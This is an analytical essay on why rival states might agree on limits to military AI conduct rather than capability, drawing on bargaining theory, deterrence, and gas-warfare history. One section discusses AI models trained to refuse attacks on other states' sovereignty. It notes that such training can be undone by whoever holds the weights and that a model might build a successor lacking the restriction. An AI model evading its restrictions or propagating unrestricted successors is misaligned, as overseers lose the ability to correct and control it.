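The United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions ban. Russia and Ukraine have both used these weapons in their current war, and the United States sent large numbers of them to Ukraine in 2023. Wan and colleagues reply that using the weapons still does more damage to a user's reputation because of the ban. They do not try to measure this damage, and it has not been enough to stop either army.

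Those three countries had never joined the ban on cluster munitions, so they broke no promise. Lithuania is a more worrying case for supporters of a new treaty because it did join, then withdrew in 2025, citing the threat from Russia. Poland or South Korea might hesitate to give up autonomous weapons for similar reasons. Cluster munitions are also recognisable objects, whereas a state that kept a treaty on autonomous drones would have to worry that a neighbour had secretly changed its own drones' software.

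Singapore also objected at the September meeting that a binding agreement would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities. South Africa wants negotiations to begin but warned against moving them out of the CCW, and Brazil called the CCW the best path, though not one to follow indefinitely. Many of the governments that would have to lead a separate process may therefore wait until 2028 to start one.

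A treaty joined only by willing states could still do some good. It could ban members from making or exporting autonomous weapons that target people, which would leave armed groups and smaller armies with fewer suppliers. It could also establish a definition of autonomous weapons that other states might later adopt. But it would not limit what the United States, China or Russia deploy against one another, because such limits require their consent.

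## Why might conduct be easier to settle than territory or capability?

Rivals can agree most easily when a deal leaves each of them about as strong as before. A state that would come out much weaker must worry that the other side will soon return and demand more. Land and advanced chips are often sources of power, so concessions over them carry this risk. Many limits on conduct carry much less of this risk, which is the main theoretical reason to expect them to be easier to settle.

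The political scientists who developed this reasoning wrote about wars and treaties, and did not compare conduct, territory and capability in AI. Their models also give some reasons to doubt that conduct is easier to settle, since bargaining over territory can be peaceful and some rules on conduct would shift power a good deal.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

Both sides lose something by fighting a war, so whatever its result, they would have done better to agree on that result in advance. Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that this is true even when one side expects to gain from the war. The puzzle is what stops rational governments from reaching such an agreement. The lack of a world government to prevent war isn't enough to explain this, because states can also settle without one.

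One of Fearon's two main answers is private information. Leaders know more than their rivals about their own forces and willingness to fight, and they have reason to exaggerate both, so a rival cannot simply take their word. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders did not believe Japan would dare attack them. Japan could hardly have proved its strength without revealing how it planned to win.

The other answer is a *commitment problem*. A deal that both sides prefer to war can still fail because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

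Fearon mentions a third possibility, that some prizes cannot be divided, but finds it less convincing because states can usually add a payment or link the dispute to another one. Powell goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), treating indivisible prizes as another kind of commitment problem. If two states want the same indivisible city, both would do better to draw lots, with the same odds that a war would give them, than to fight, but the loser might not hand over the city.

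### How a power shift can rule out a deal

Suppose states A and B dispute the income from an oil field, worth 1 this year and 1 next year. They can divide the income each year or fight. A war this year would decide who gets both years' income and would cost each side 0.2. B has a 70% chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 to B and 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 to A.

Together the two states would get 1.6 from a war and 2 from peace. Any agreement that gives B between 1.2 and 1.6 over the two years leaves neither side worse off than it would be if they fought. These agreements make up the *bargaining range*.

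If B stays equally strong, fighting next year for that year's income alone would be worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 to B, so A will have to give B at least that much then to avoid a war. B can therefore accept 0.7 this year, since 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.

Suppose the deal weakens B, perhaps by making it withdraw from a mountain pass, and its chance of winning next year falls to 10%. Fighting would then cost B more than it could expect to gain, so A could keep all of next year's income. B would need 1.2 this year to match what it could get by fighting now, but there is only 1 to give, so B goes to war. Both sides would have preferred a deal giving B 0.7 each year to war, and A would gladly promise this, but B has no reason to believe that A would keep the promise once B was weak.

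| B's chance of winning next year | What B can count on next year | What B needs this year | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 55% | 0.35 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 40% | 0.2 | 1 | Just |
| 25% | 0.05 | 1.15 | No |
| 10% | 0 | 1.2 | No |

A deal is possible only while B's chance of winning stays at 40% or more. B can accept some loss of power if A compensates it enough immediately, but A cannot give more than it has. Powell notes in a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, that foreign aid or a loan could ease the problem by increasing what the rising side can offer up front.

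The 40% threshold also assumes that A dictates the terms next year. If B could make the final offer, it could keep 0.3 of next year's income even with a 10% chance of winning, because A would rather give up that much than fight, so a deal would still be possible. Powell shows more generally that, whoever makes the offers, bargaining is certain to fail when the power shift from one round to the next is larger than the total the two sides would save by not fighting.

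Powell shows that this condition covers three situations that scholars had treated separately: a rival is growing stronger, whoever strikes first has an advantage, or the disputed object is itself a source of power. If two states care a great deal about the future and a war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, peace is in danger in all three situations once the chance of winning shifts by more than 25 percentage points. If the war would destroy only 5%, a shift of a little over 5 points is enough.

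The last result matters for AI because the alternative to an agreement is probably not war. If talks between Washington and Beijing fail, both will most likely go on competing as they do now, with export controls, espionage and more spending. Powell's condition applies to any way of securing a share of the benefits that involves losses, and Powell also uses it to explain coups and rigid legislation. If the two governments think they would lose fairly little from continued rivalry, even a modest decline in relative power could make an agreement unacceptable.

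### Do people behave this way?

These explanations are hard to test on real wars because historians cannot rerun a crisis with the power shift removed. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) reports laboratory experiments designed to separate the effect of a commitment problem from that of private information, by comparing how often bargaining ended in conflict with and without each.

In Quek's laboratory experiment, the commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. Private information made no significant difference when power was shifting, though it might matter more between states whose relative power is stable. Quek also studied Japan's 1941 decision to go to war with the United States, to see whether the commitment problem was present outside the laboratory, and found that the historical evidence agreed with the experimental results.

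The experiments support the first half of the argument, that an expected loss of power makes people fight when they could have settled. They did not test the second half, that limits on conduct avoid such a loss. People in a laboratory also risk far less than a government does and don't answer to generals, voters or allies.

### Bargaining over land

Territory seems the obvious example of a prize that changes the balance of power, because a state that gains land also gains people, resources and better positions, which it can use to demand more. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models this situation and finds that, even so, the weaker side usually does not fight over the first village.

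In Fearon's model, two states repeatedly divide territory, and each state's current share determines its chance of winning a later war. As long as that chance changes smoothly with the amount of land, war never happens. The stronger side takes one slice after another, each just small enough that the other side would rather give it up than fight. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, called this "salami tactics".

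Under this kind of peace, if a little more land greatly improves an army's chances of winning, the weaker state gradually loses nearly everything without a war. If extra land makes little difference, the two sides move towards a roughly equal division and stay there.

War becomes possible when ceding territory would sharply shift the odds of winning a war. If a river runs halfway between two capitals, and an army that crosses it can easily take the other side's capital, a state cannot give up even a narrow strip of its own bank, because it could not then resist later demands. Fearon gives the Golan Heights, which overlook northern Israel, as an example of such strategic territory. The odds can also jump when land can be ceded only in large pieces, such as whole islands.

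Powell thinks this danger is smaller than Fearon's model implies. In that model, if states are patient enough, a jump of any size can cause a war, because the losses from fighting become trivial next to an endless stream of future benefits. Powell finds it more natural to assume that war destroys a fixed fraction of those benefits. Only a fairly large jump then leads to war, and most rivers and hills would not produce one that large.

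Territory is not always hard to settle. The end of Fearon's paper has the useful comparison for AI, a case in which the disputed object has no effect on power. Suppose a state values next year's benefits 10% less than this year's, and a war would hurt it as much as losing a year's use of all the disputed land. If the land did not affect military strength, the state would give up a tenth of it at once and the dispute would end. If the state's chance of winning a war equalled its share of the land, it would give up only a hundredth in the first round. It would take ten rounds to give up a tenth, and the demands would continue after that.

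### Would a limit on conduct leave power unchanged?

Some limits on AI conduct are close to Fearon's case of bargaining over something that does not affect power. When Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, neither country gave up a warhead, a chip or a model, and neither had reason to think the other would be in a better position to make demands the following year. In the worked example, an agreement like this would have left B's chance of winning at about 70%.

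Chips are more like land, because each one that China buys can help train models that may later strengthen its armed forces or economy, and so its position in the next negotiation. They also come in small units, which should make gradual bargaining possible. Washington can license a slightly better chip, or a few thousand more of an old one. The current arrangement, in which Chinese companies can buy some good Nvidia chips but not the best, looks like the middle of such a process. But if a small advantage in computing power led to a large military advantage, each concession would make the next demand harder to resist, as with land in the more dangerous version of Fearon's model.

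Some capability limits may still be easier to agree than some conduct limits. In these models, a deal fails because of a power shift, and a cap on both sides could prevent one. Suppose B was going to fall from 70% to 10% anyway because A's AI industry was growing faster. A rule about who may authorise a missile launch would not help B, but a cap that held both countries at their present relative strength would remove B's reason to act now. For the cap to work, A would have to be willing to give up its expected lead, and B would have to be able to check that it had.

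Powell doubts that power shifts are often large enough to cause wars, partly because a state that sees itself falling behind can spend more on its armed forces. AI progress could be an exception if it gave one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that that country could impose its will on its rivals.

Some rules on conduct would also directly change the balance of power. The state that is better at hacking would lose more from a ban on using AI agents to break into foreign computer networks. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would matter most to an army whose radio links the enemy could jam, since its remotely piloted drones would be useless without a signal. Predicting how hard a rule will be to negotiate therefore requires asking how each side's prospects would change if both obeyed it, because whether the rule mentions conduct or hardware is a rough guide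 at best.

Limits that don't affect the balance of power may also bring smaller benefits. Powell points out that deterring an enemy year after year can be so expensive that a government considers war instead, though most models of war leave out the cost of armies in peacetime. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or towards dictatorship. A cap on AI capabilities could save both countries some of the expense of their race, whereas a rule that keeps people in charge of nuclear weapons makes an accident less likely but doesn't reduce that expense. Such a rule is probably easier to agree on partly because less is at stake.

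### Can a state go back on its restraint?

A government that has given up a province usually has to fight to get it back, and by then its rival may have fortified the land. In Fearon's territorial model, a state that wants to resist a land grab does best to resist immediately, before the other side can turn the land into military strength.

Restraint in using AI is often easier to undo than a limit on capability. If the United States told its forces not to let software choose targets, it could withdraw the order the day it learned that China had broken the same rule, and it would still have its weapons, models and chips. Obeying the rule this year would therefore do little to weaken the country next year, which is why a deal remains possible in the worked example. But a country that has not built data centres, or has not trained its most advanced models, needs months or years to catch up.

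The usual precedent is the restraint on using gas in the Second World War. A passage by Schelling, quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, describes this restraint as voluntary and reciprocal, enforced only by the threat that the other side would use gas too. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives a similar example from the Cold War. Each superpower could leave the other's spy satellites alone because it could shoot some down if its own were attacked.

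The argument from reversibility has two weaknesses. If a state can resume the restricted conduct overnight, so can its rival, and in secret. The threat to respond in kind also deters little if the first violation does most of the damage. If an AI-run cyberattack could disable much of a rival's command network in an hour, the victim would gain little from being free to launch its own attack afterwards. Each side would then be tempted to break the rule first, as in Powell's analysis of first strikes. The argument works best for conduct that brings a gradual advantage, such as letting drones select their own targets over months of fighting.

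Some restraint is also harder to undo than it looks. An army that has never trained with autonomous weapons would not use them well in the first week, even if it had thousands in storage.

### One rule for the leader and the laggard

A rule such as "no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon" sets the same terms for the country with the best models as for the country with the tenth best, so negotiators don't have to agree on who is ahead. Leaders have reason to hide or exaggerate what their systems can do. Avoiding that question therefore reduces the problem of private information, which Fearon identified as a cause of failed bargaining.

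Rival countries negotiating a capability limit can hardly avoid the question of which of them may be ahead. If both accept the same ceiling, the leader gives up more or the follower gets permission to catch up. If each gets its own ceiling, negotiators have to specify which country may have more.

Even-handed deals are also easier to enforce, according to Fearon's 1998 model. After two states agree on terms, each repeatedly decides whether to comply. A state that cheats gains until the other side notices, and then cooperation ends. A deal holds if the future matters enough to both sides and each can detect cheating quickly. The side with the worse terms is more likely to cheat because it has less to lose if cooperation ends.

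How evenly an agreement divides its benefits can greatly affect how quickly cheating must be detected. Suppose an agreement produces total benefits worth 1 a year. A cheater gets 1.5 a year until the other side finds out, after which cooperation collapses and each side loses 0.5 a year. Both discount the future at 10% a year. If they split the benefits equally, the agreement survives as long as cheating is detected within about seven years. If the split is 90 to 10, the state with the smaller share will cheat unless its rival would notice within about three and a half years. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that fair terms can partly make up for poor monitoring.

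Fearon's result about equal terms applies to states that would suffer equally without a deal. A state that would suffer more has a reason to keep to a bad bargain. It is not obvious which of the two countries would suffer more without a deal on AI. The United States has the stronger models, but its companies and hospitals depend heavily on software that AI can attack.

The same rule can also affect states very unequally. A rule that a person must approve every strike sounds neutral, but it would restrict an air force that plans to send out thousands of cheap drones at once far more than one that expects to fly a few hundred well-planned missions. The first air force would see the rule as a limit on its strength. Shared wording helps governments present a deal as fair at home and avoid an argument about rankings, but it does not guarantee an equal burden.

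### Clear lines

Rivals who cannot talk freely, or don't trust what they hear, need limits that both will recognise without much explanation. Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that these limits, known as *focal points*, have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree.

Schelling's best example is again poison gas in the Second World War. The two sides could have settled on other rules, such as allowing gas only against soldiers or only in defence, and some of these might have been fairer. But banning gas completely spared them from having to agree on how much to allow, where and when. In Korea, the United States drew the line between atomic weapons and all others. A limit on the size of atomic bombs would have been much harder to maintain, because no particular size stands out.

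Some limits on AI conduct are clear, such as "never" or "only a person may decide". A cap on computing power requires a number, and there is little reason to choose one number over another that is 20% higher. The clearest capability limits would be a total ban or a freeze at the current level, and states would find either very hard to accept.

Other conduct limits are as blurred as a cap. In the understanding Bessent reported in November 2026, for example, "involved" and "major" are both matters of degree.

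Territorial limits can be as clear as limits on conduct. Schelling's other examples of clear lines include the 38th parallel in Korea, the river along Korea's northern border and the strait between Taiwan and mainland China. Geography may even supply better lines than AI does, since everyone can see when an army crosses water, but nobody can photograph the moment a software recommendation becomes a decision.

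A river can make a good boundary because two armies can easily recognise it and stop there. But it is hard to bargain over if crossing it changes who would win a war, as in Fearon's example, because neither side can then safely agree to move the line. Territorial lines are therefore often easier to keep than to redraw. A rule about AI conduct may be able to use a clear line without endangering either side's security.

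Clarity has a drawback here as well. An absolute ban cannot be adjusted by a few per cent to satisfy a government that thinks it is losing out, so the two sides may have to compensate that government elsewhere, for example in trade. Schelling warns that the only line both sides can recognise may favour one of them, and that if they cross it they may not find another in time.

Schelling also explains why a state might refuse to discuss limits at all. American leaders in the 1950s were more likely to answer a local attack with atomic weapons if they believed the war would stay limited. Moscow could therefore discourage an atomic response by refusing to talk about how to limit such a war. A government today might similarly prefer to leave its rivals unsure how far its automated defences would go. For such a government, a rule on conduct would reduce the risk of disaster but also weaken a useful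 threat.

### Why a lasting deal takes longer to reach

Fearon's 1998 paper shows that when governments expect to deal with each other for decades, an agreement can be easier to enforce but slower to negotiate. They have good reason to keep the agreement, but also to hold out for better terms, because they will have to live with those terms for a long time.

In the model, two states must choose between two versions of a deal. Each prefers a different version and waits for the other to give in. Suppose one version gives a state 60% of the benefits and the other gives it 40%, and each side loses 0.2 a year without a deal. If neither gives in at once and both discount the future at 10% a year, the average wait is 20 months. If they care more about the future and discount it at 5%, the average wait doubles to 40 months.

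The delay also depends on how far apart the two versions are. If the choice were between 51% and 49%, the average wait at a 10% discount rate would be less than two months. A conduct limit that hardly favours either side should therefore be fairly quick to negotiate, even if both governments expect it to last. A permanent cap on computing power could easily favour one country for a generation, so each would have reason to wait for better terms. A temporary or easily revised cap might be easier to agree on, but each side would have less to lose by breaking it near the end.

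The two governments could reduce the delay by starting with a modest rule and a date for reviewing it. This would lower the stakes of the first round, but both governments would also be more likely to treat that round as practice for the next.

But quick agreement can be a bad sign. In Fearon's model, states have no reason to bargain hard over a deal that nobody can enforce. A government can concede the wording at once because it does not intend to comply or does not expect its rival to. Xi's statement that AI should always remain under human control may have been easy to make because it did not require anything specific. In Geneva, by contrast, the governments that opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons fought over the word "negotiate", evidently because they thought it could harm their interests.

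## When would limits on conduct leave the main danger in place?

A rule on conduct holds only while each side can punish the other for breaking it, but AI might one day make one country too strong to punish. That country could then break its promises about how it uses AI, just when its rivals most needed it to keep them.

Such a lead is the *decisive strategic advantage* mentioned earlier. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the term for the position of a state that can get its way by every available means and keep doing so indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists ways AI might produce one, such as cyberattacks that completely disable a rival's ability to retaliate and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. Most of these arguments assume superintelligence as researchers define it, not as the Trump administration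 does.

Negotiators face the commitment problem in its most extreme form. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that other countries could not constrain a state with a decisive advantage, even if it broke treaties it had signed earlier, so they would have to rely on its goodwill. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more likely than not to gain such an advantage. A reader who had studied the same question replied that the chance was below 10%, mainly because a rival's nuclear forces are so hard to eliminate.

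### Can a state promise not to use overwhelming power?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could promise not to "trample" its rivals (threaten their survival), even if AI made this easy. They focus on the United States because it may get very powerful AI well before anyone else. The promise would be in the United States' own interest, since a frightened rival might start a preventive war to stop it from getting that far ahead.

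They identify two reasons why rivals might not believe the promise. The first, the *power-shift problem*, is that the promise has to hold after the United States has become far stronger, when penalties that matter today might seem trivial. A trillion-dollar fine would mean little to a country whose economy AI had multiplied many times over.

The second problem is that intentions can change, which Patell and Guest call *type shift*. An American government might sincerely intend to show restraint and then lose an election, or its officials might change their minds once domination was within reach. Their records would be a poor guide, because nobody in government has ever held that much power.

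States usually make their promises more believable through *costly signals*, which work best when a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to send them. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of signal.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public pledge | Domination may be worth more than a good reputation |
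| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Paying for research on making AI follow rules | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to pay for that research | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping the promise | Leaving valuable assets with a third country | The assets may be worth too little |

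Sunk and installment costs fail for the same reason. A state that secretly plans to dominate its rivals has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful state does, so it will accept these costs just as readily while it waits. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but in Patell and Guest's basic model only if it is at least as large as the gain an aggressive state expects from domination. A damaged reputation seems unlikely to be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and foreign governments would by then have lost most of their ability to do so.

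Reducible costs look more promising. For example, the United States could house many AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But American forces might capture them first, and the United States might have so many others by then that losing these would do it little harm.

Patell and Guest also suggest changing American institutions, for example by requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. This requirement would need careful wording, because an AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and end within an hour. A 2014 bill on consultation might not have covered such an attack, because it applied to combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week.

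### Could the AI itself refuse?

The most complete solution would be to make an attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. The United States might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or that refuse to use them against another country's independence.

A developer could begin by writing respect for sovereignty into its *model specification*, a document that describes how a model should behave, and training the model to follow it. The text would be some evidence of American intentions even if officials could get around the training, and Patell and Guest suggest public procedures for changing the text. But a rival would be completely reassured only if every capable American system reliably refused orders to violate another state's sovereignty, whoever gave them.

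Nobody can guarantee today that a model will keep to a restriction it was trained to follow. Users often find ways to make models do things their developers meant to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A government planning an attack would probably have the weights. Its rival would also need to know that the government had no secret model without the restriction.

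Even a model that always refused to help its owner dominate others could do so indirectly. It might make a discovery in ordinary science that engineers later turned into a weapon without its help. It might also help build a successor without this restriction. To prevent this, each generation would have to refuse to build a successor that lacked the restriction. But developers need to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a restriction that nobody can remove would make this harder.

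Governments could instead build the restriction into the weapons themselves. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which could fire only after an enemy attacked, and missiles that would disable themselves on entering a rival's airspace. The second idea is simpler, because a missile's location is much easier to establish than who started a war. Either way, restricted weapons would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, or the rival would worry about the rest.

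Patell and Guest are more hopeful when they drop the assumption that the rival is sure of the worst. Suppose its leaders think a preventive war would be 30% as bad as being trampled. They would then attack if they saw more than a 30% chance of being trampled. If they were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, and saw a 50% chance that it would misuse that advantage, they would attack. But if they saw only a 60% chance that such an advantage was possible and, if it was, a 70% chance that the United States would get it, the same 50% chance of misuse would put the risk of being trampled at 21%, and they would wait. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why modest reassurance might be enough. It might also need to work for only a few years, until the rival caught up.

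A war with the United States could easily turn nuclear, so the real threshold for attacking is probably much higher than 30%. The threshold for sabotage could be much lower, because a cyberattack on a data centre costs less and might never be traced.

### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to threaten exactly this. They think a major power would not let another use AI to gain permanent dominance, but would spy on its most advanced projects and disable any that seemed about to succeed. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

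Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. They argue that this could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, or that humans could lose control of the result. They think states could sabotage such a project because the most advanced AI needs huge data centres, which give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. A state would begin with mild interference and escalate if the rival continued. Since the aim is to stop a project before it succeeds, the threat can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

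Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a state gains little by giving in to a threat of sabotage, because it would lose about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the project, since the state would have to spend heavily on protection, and that a state which protected its project and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions. The first part of this reply is convincing, but the second is weaker because any company with a valuable data centre has ordinary reasons to guard it against thieves and hackers.

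David Abecassis, another critic, warns that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years according to most projections, and that states with good information about each other's projects could agree on an earlier warning point.

In its more developed form, MAIM is a capability limit backed by threats. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would lead to inspections, because governments would prefer reliable information to constant espionage and the risk of mistaken attacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, makes the threat explicit by allowing "Protective Actions" against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, including limited military intervention as a last resort.

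### Would AI make one country that powerful?

James Fearon, whose work on bargaining supplies much of the theory behind these worries, thinks AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once. It would need to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could test in advance. The rival could add decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a near-perfect missile defence would not be enough, because a desperate government could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities,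 much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Fearon uses North Korea to illustrate how little economic strength counts against nuclear weapons. Its economy is tiny beside those of the United States, China and South Korea, but its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. Even if AI made the American economy ten times larger, invading China would still risk the destruction of American cities.

If Fearon is right, China and the United States could still punish each other for breaking a promise, whichever of them led in AI. His argument applies much less to countries without nuclear weapons. He also accepts that AI might help a country seize territory that its opponent cared less about, and that China could use better targeting against American forces in an attack on Taiwan.

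Leaders may also act on mistaken fears. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more than what it can do. But he gives reasons why China might not attack American AI projects even if those projects were ahead. China might prefer to steal or copy the results and put them to use faster, or it might doubt that the US government could control what an American company had built.

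*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also gives reasons to doubt that a preventive war is likely. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to stop the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would rise sharply if one country could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis, after all, the United States risked nuclear war over a threatened change in the balance of power. They add that AI coding agents are arguably an early stage of such self-improvement, so officials may soon stop finding the idea far-fetched.

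A lead in AI that cancelled nuclear deterrence looks unlikely, but it is easier to imagine a government fearing one. A limit on conduct would do little to calm that fear if the government's rival could abandon the limit once it was far enough ahead.

### Bargaining over the source of the power

States can also negotiate over whatever is making one of them stronger. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would let its rival become frightened enough to attack when it could instead give up some of its future strength. In his model, two states bargain over a territory and the weapons that determine who would win a war over it. He proves that if they can divide the weapons freely and each knows the other's strength, they never fight, however fast the balance would otherwise shift.

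In the earlier worked example, Chadefaux's solution would have A give up enough military strength to keep B's chance of winning at 40% or more. A would not have to promise B generous terms later, because B would still be strong enough to insist on them.

Under the 1922 naval treaty, one of Chadefaux's examples, the United States scrapped 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. It had been building a fleet that would have overtaken Britain's. After the Second World War, France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority that could inspect them and fine violators. Germany could still grow richer, but it could not easily have used its steel to arm in secret. An AI agreement modelled on the coal and steel authority might let both countries expand their data centres under joint supervision, though Chadefaux wrote long before anyone proposed this.

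Capability limits are better suited to chips and data centres than to knowledge, because a country cannot give up what its engineers have learned but needs physical equipment to use it on a large scale. Limiting that equipment could therefore address a danger that a promise about conduct cannot, provided each side could check the other's computing.

Chadefaux also explains when such a bargain fails. Some capabilities do not come in small amounts. A country's first nuclear weapon changes its position suddenly, and the first AI able to improve itself might do the same. Concessions to one rival can also leave a state weaker against others. Domestic politics may also obstruct a bargain. In 1930 an assassin tried to kill the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, after he signed a treaty limiting the navy.

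The most serious obstacle for AI is probably that the same computing power makes a country both stronger and richer. A state that gives up a battleship saves money, but one that gives up a data centre loses medical research and commercial software as well as military strength. Chadefaux shows that in such cases war becomes possible again if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because it will not accept a loss now in return for peace later. He suggests that a rising democracy facing a declining autocracy might be the most dangerous pairing, because elected leaders tend to be less patient. Nobody has tested this, but it would describe the United States and China if the United States pulled far ahead.

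### Why would the leader accept a cap?

A country that expects to win the race may see little reason to stop. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, opposed a ban on superintelligence, arguing that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test this reasoning with a model in which a leader and a follower each decide whether to race or pause. They assume, based on surveys of AI researchers, that racing brings a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would harm both countries.

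Each country's best choice depends mainly on how bad it thinks the catastrophe would be. In a simplified version of the model, the leader is sure to win if it races, and a safe victory is worth 1. Racing is then worth 0.85 minus 15% of the harm from the catastrophe. If the leader values a joint pause at 0.5, it should prefer the pause once it puts that harm above about 2.3. A government that feared human extinction would put the harm far higher.

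In the full model, the two countries can end up in any of four situations:

- If both fear a catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does.
- If they fear it somewhat less, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so.
- A leader with a comfortable margin may pause while the follower races to overtake it.
- If both fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe, they race.

The last outcome is most likely when the two countries are nearly level. That is bad news for the United States and China, because Peter Wildeford and Delaney, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, judged in 2025 that the two countries were probably only months apart.

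Roussel and colleagues show that self-interest does not always favour racing, although they concede that the room for a pause looks limited at present. In their model, a pause is a temporary slowdown for the sake of safety, so a leader that is far enough ahead can pause and still win. They do not show that a leader would give up its lead. A leader would find it much harder to accept a permanent cap, or one that let the follower catch up.

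A leading state might still accept a cap to avoid something worse, such as sabotage or a preventive war. Fear of losing control of its own AI would give it another reason to accept. If it thought all these risks were small, it would probably keep building and offer promises about conduct instead.

### When a limit on conduct is enough

None of these researchers set out to say when conduct limits are enough, but their arguments suggest an answer. If one country breaks the limits, the other must still be able to retaliate in a way its rival fears. For the United States and China, that probably means keeping a nuclear force that AI cannot disarm. The wronged country must also discover the breach before its rival has gained too much from it. Both governments need to believe these conditions hold, because a government that wrongly thinks it is about to lose its deterrent may attack.

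The conditions are easier to meet if AI advances gradually and the follower stays close behind, because a promise of restraint then has to last only until the follower catches up. It also helps if the rule covers something neither country wants to do. The United States and China would both suffer from an accidental nuclear launch, so keeping people in charge of launch decisions is worthwhile even if one of them later pulls far ahead in AI.

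If one country's AI began to improve itself quickly, and a rival expected the resulting system to defeat its nuclear forces, rules about launch decisions or autonomous drones would not reduce the main danger. The two governments would have to limit the research or the computing power behind it.

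## How well have earlier limits on conduct between rivals held?

Rivals have kept some limits on conduct for decades and broken others within weeks. Most armies did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, but rules protecting merchant sailors from submarines broke down in both world wars. The limits that lasted usually covered conduct that gave neither side much advantage, and they were simple enough that a breach was obvious. Some limits on weapons also lasted for decades, so history only partly supports the idea that rivals can agree on limits to conduct more easily than limits to capability.

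### Poison gas

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war but let countries keep it. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each stockpiled tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, according to CNAS. The United States and Japan had not ratified the protocol. Yet the main armies in Europe hardly used gas against one another in six years of fighting.

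The powers that fought the Second World War had learned from the First that gas would not win battles. Nobody knew this in 1915, when Germany released 170 tons of chlorine at Ypres because it wanted to break the stalemate on the Western Front and feared that France would use gas first. Britain replied with chlorine a few months later. Gas had killed about 90,000 people by the end of the war. This was less than 1% of the dead, because soldiers with masks usually survived it.

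Gas still had some military value in 1939. It forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. Britain planned to use it if Germany invaded, mainly against ports the Germans had captured. But each side expected the other to reply with gas, which would have made the war more horrible without giving either an advantage. Neither side could have used gas secretly, because the victims would have known at once. Leaders could also keep gas in central stores, where a junior officer could not use it by mistake.

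The ban has done much less to protect people who could not retaliate. Japan used gas against China, which had none. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s and the Syrian government used it against its own people, although all three governments had joined the protocol. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian troops.

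### Submarines and the bombing of cities

Under the traditional law of naval war, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship and get the crew to safety before sinking it. A surface warship could do this, but a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew.

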